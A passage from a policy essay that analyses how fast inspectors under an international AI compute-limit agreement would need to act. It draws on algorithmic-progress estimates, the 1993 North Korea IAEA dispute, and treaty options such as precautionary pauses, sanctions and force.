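*days* = *FLOP limit* ÷ (*number of chips* × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)

The formula again assumes that H100s run at 40% of their top speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28.9 days, 10,000 in 2.9 days and 100,000 in about seven hours. With the faster number format that Scher and colleagues assume, these times would be less than half as long.

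As with uranium, the time needed depends on the starting form. Chips still in crates would take perhaps two or three weeks to install before training could start, while a half-trained model needs only the rest of its training run. For a finished model the time is effectively zero, since an operator can copy it to another city in minutes.

Monthly inspections would therefore be far too rare at a declared site with 10,000 chips, which could finish ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP between visits. Such a site needs permanent monitoring. At an undeclared site, the amount of training done before an inspection depends on how quickly inspectors can follow up a tip. In 24 days, the longest the Iran deal allowed after a formal request, 1,000 chips would complete 83% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and 10,000 chips would complete eight runs. In one day, the limit in MIRI's draft, 10,000 chips would complete about a third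 of one run.

That comparison is too generous to the inspectors because it assumes the run starts when somebody reports it. The paper mill had already been running for 14 days when the engineer reported it. The next table shows the largest site inspectors could reach before the run ended, with and without such a head start.

| Days already run before the tip | Days from tip to entry | Largest site, limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest site, limit of 10²⁵ FLOP |
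|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28,900 H100s | 289,000 H100s |
| 0 | 24 | 1,200 H100s | 12,000 H100s |
| 14 | 1 | 1,900 H100s | 19,300 H100s |
| 14 | 24 | 760 H100s | 7,600 H100s |

If a run has no head start, cutting the delay from 24 days to one lets inspectors stop it at a site 24 times as large. If it has a 14-day head start, the same cut lets them stop it at a site only about 2.5 times as large, and shortening the delay below one day adds little. Under the 10²⁴ limit, halving the one-day delay would raise the largest site they could stop in time from 1,900 chips to 2,000, whereas a tip that came a week sooner would raise it to 3,600.

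A site with 100,000 chips could finish the run in seven hours, too quickly for an inspection prompted by a tip during the run to stop it, but construction may reveal a site that large long before the run starts. Medium-sized sites in existing buildings are harder to catch in time, because they can finish within days and are small enough to go unnoticed until then.

### Better algorithms shorten the deadline

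Estimates differ widely on how fast better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Its second calculation, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gives a factor of nine.

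The range is so wide because newer models usually have better algorithms and also use more computing power. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed families of models that differed in size but not in training method. They had enough data on only three, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the estimates from those three differed widely.

The table shows what these rates would do to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

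| Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | Time on 1,000 H100s after one year | Time on 1,000 H100s after two years | H100s needed to finish in 29 days after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 days | 29 days | 1,000 |
| 2 | 14 days | 7 days | 250 |
| 6 | 5 days | 19 hours | 28 |
| 50 | 14 hours | 17 minutes | 1 |

At a factor of six a year, a 24-day procedure that is barely fast enough today would be far too slow within a year. After about two years and four months, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone own could do as much in 29 days as 1,000 chips can now.

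Small sites may benefit less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains depend heavily on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at a factor of 22,000, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it could be as little as 20. That is only mildly comforting, because one H100 can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in under half a minute, and a hidden site would be used for much larger runs. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 computing levels, to one change in model design, the switch to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like that, an inspection timetable could be adequate for years and then become too slow within months.

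Faster algorithms also create a legal problem. If a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP now takes a sixth of that, its developer can train it without breaking a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so inspectors would have no violation to find. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, distinguishes this from the problem of hidden sites because even perfect monitoring would not solve it. The parties would have to lower the limit. Under Article XIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's technical body would test newly trained models to decide when to lower it. Each reduction would also shorten the time inspectors had to reach a site.

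### Is the deadline days or months?

All these deadlines aim to prevent a single forbidden run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a longer period, the time a cheating country would need to catch up with one that kept its promise to pause. In the paper's economic model, the cheating country starts six months behind and, at the start of a pause, would need 12 months to catch up. This is because it at first gets about four fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leading country, which has stopped producing new ones.

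The follower keeps gaining chips during the pause, though. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a cheater would need only 5.74 months to catch up. A 24-day access delay would use up about 7% of the original 12 months and 14% of the shorter period. That is tolerable, but the warning time keeps shrinking as the pause continues, so the same delay uses up more of it.

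In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries only while a cheater needs at least 6.89 months, which holds until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth joining from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need just 4.4 months to catch up.

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that ten times the computing speeds up research only about threefold, whereas it speeds up a run of fixed size tenfold. Still, his model helps to explain why people disagree about how quick inspectors must be. Someone who thinks a single AI model above the limit could be catastrophic needs inspectors to arrive within days, while someone who mainly fears that a rival will take the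 lead can probably wait several weeks, at least early in a pause.

### Where the days go

Baker and colleagues doubt that faster checks are worth paying for past a certain point. They estimate that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed, so checking records daily instead of monthly would cost about 30 times as much. If governments need days to ask for explanations and decide what to do, detecting a violation a few hours sooner may not be a priority. At the paper mill, assessment and voting took 18 of the 21 days. Hours still matter after the official notice, though, because operators can then delete the logs.

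The easiest way to shorten the delay may be to cut the time governments spend arguing about what the evidence means. Daley suggests that they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. For example, they could agree that an insider's report plus an unexplained 5 MW load at an undeclared building is enough for an inspection. They would still argue about whether a particular case met the test, but that should take less time than agreeing on a test during a crisis.

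### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA shows that the politics can take a long time even when the evidence is good. In May 1992 the country gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material, which included less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted all of this in one operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples showed signs of several operations, and the plutonium didn't match the waste. According to the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then head of the agency, compared the two to gloves that didn't match, which meant that another pair must exist somewhere.

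The missing waste was the best lead. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs pointed to two places where it might be. In September 1992, IAEA officials had visited the first, which they were told was a one-storey building, but photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey that was now underground. North Korea had covered the second with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

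| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February 1993 | Blix formally demands a *special inspection* of both sites |
| 25 February | The IAEA's board sees the photographs and backs him |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1 April | The board finds North Korea in breach and reports it to the UN Security Council |
| 11 May | The Security Council "invites" North Korea to comply |
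| 16 June 1994 | The United States proposes sanctions |
| 21 October 1994 | The two countries sign the Agreed Framework |

North Korea insisted that the sites were military. Blix replied that military equipment did not exempt them from inspection, and offered arrangements to protect legitimate secrets. The IAEA's board found a breach 51 days after the demand, which was quick by diplomatic standards. By then the mill could have finished a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and been well into another.

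Matters then slowed down. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history, describes the Security Council as reluctant to act. China and Pakistan abstained even on the mild resolution of May 1993. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but continued to obstruct inspections. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded its reactor in a way that made it nearly impossible to reconstruct how much plutonium the fuel had produced. Wiping a data center's logs would have much the same effect and take only minutes.

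When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang the next day and found a way to end the standoff. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its existing nuclear programme, with the IAEA checking the freeze, in return for fuel oil and two reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to enter the two suspect sites, and they never did, because the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled them.

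Critics complained that the United States had paid North Korea to stop doing something it should never have done. But as Fischer explains, the American government had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as it made no more. A government could face the same choice over AI, and might accept never learning what a site had trained if someone could confirm that its chips were now off.

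### Counting refusal as a violation

The IAEA's board could condemn North Korea without finding the missing plutonium, because the country's refusal to cooperate was itself a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI. An agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, or the parties could presume that a host who refuses is hiding something. Either would make stalling much less useful, since inspectors would no longer need to prove what was inside.

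The presumption is dangerous when the tip is wrong. North Korea also kept Americans out of the tunnels at Kumchang-ri for nine months, and they turned out to be empty. Treating refusal as a procedural violation is safer because the host is punished only for refusing, much as the American 60-day policy can penalise a buyer whose government blocks a check. But if the penalty is lighter than the one for a forbidden run, a guilty host will refuse and accept it, and if it is equally heavy, an innocent host with military secrets will be treated as a cheat. Offering managed access first, as Blix did, makes a heavy penalty fairer because the host can then protect its secrets without refusing.

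### Switching the chips off

Stopping the computing at a disputed site while the argument continues may be a better response. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires operators to switch off chips at declared sites that inspectors can't check adequately. Baker and colleagues would reserve a *precautionary pause* for extreme cases. Inspectors could then demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation.

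A pause makes a slow procedure much less harmful, and it is fairly cheap if the tip is wrong. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their calculations. At that price, pausing 10,000 chips for 24 days would cost about $11.5 million. If a country had 20 such pauses a year and two thirds of them hit innocent sites, it would waste about $150 million of computing a year. Pausing a million chips for 24 days would cost over $1 billion, though, and users would lose services they relied on. A rival might also send false tips to slow a competitor.

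Inspectors could meter the mill's power line outside the fence and watch for generators, so the host would not have to let anyone into the building. But cutting the power also erases the chips' working memory, which holds the best evidence of the current job, so the rule should require the operator to save the job and seal the drives first. These measures don't help if the host has already finished the run or moved the servers.

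Article VII of the draft mentions another way to enforce a pause, using chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. This would work even if the host refused to shut the chips down itself, but outsiders could also shut down a country's AI services by mistake or out of malice. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring tools that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. But if the accused country is one of those parties, it can keep its own chips running by withholding approval.

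### Raising the pressure in steps

Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps for dealing with ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification. They could then concentrate on the suspicious site or organisation, for instance by interviewing more of its staff and checking more of its computing jobs. If doubts remained, they could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allowed, up to reading the developer's code. A pause would come next, followed by partial penalties.

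An innocent host would usually be cleared at an early step and lose little, but a guilty one can use every step to gain time. If the host takes five days to answer the first question, as Article XI of the draft allows, 10,000 chips could do 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the next step began. It would be safer to start the pause at a large site when the first question is sent and lift it as soon as the host gives a convincing answer.

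Partial penalties are meant for states that commit many small violations that no one can fully prove. If the evidence makes guilt 30% likely each time, other states could impose 30% of the full penalty each time, so a state would no longer gain by keeping its violations ambiguous. But if those estimates were accurate, seven in ten of the penalties would fall on innocent states. That may be acceptable for an extra inspection or a small fine, but not for anything that causes lasting damage.

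### Sanctions, withdrawal and force

Under the draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by ordering extra monitoring, making a state give up chips or calling for sanctions. Other countries can impose sanctions without entering the site and lift them if the tip proves wrong, though companies may never recover the business they lost. The main weakness of sanctions is that they are slow. The United States proposed sanctions on North Korea 16 months after Blix's demand, and in that time the mill could complete about 17 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban on selling more chips would also not affect the chips already in the building.

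A host under pressure may leave the agreement, as North Korea threatened to do with three months' notice. Article XV of the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips under supervision. If followed, this rule would stop a state from avoiding inspection by leaving, but a government that has just refused an inspection may well refuse to give up or disable its chips too.

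Article XII then permits what the draft calls *Protective Actions*, including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. These actions require credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. They should be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

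Scher and colleagues argue that being explicit about force strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. Force may also be the only response fast enough to stop a large run by a government that ignores everything else. But it cannot recover a model that the operators have already copied elsewhere, and a nuclear-armed state might break a promise not to retaliate. Force can also end any access inspectors still have. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

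The article lets a single member act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The United States and China could presumably use their vetoes in that review too.

Such readings can be wrong. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, which officials had linked to nerve gas partly because of a soil sample. Many experts later doubted the evidence, but by then there was no working factory to inspect. An airstrike on the paper mill would likewise destroy the servers that could show whether the engineer was right.
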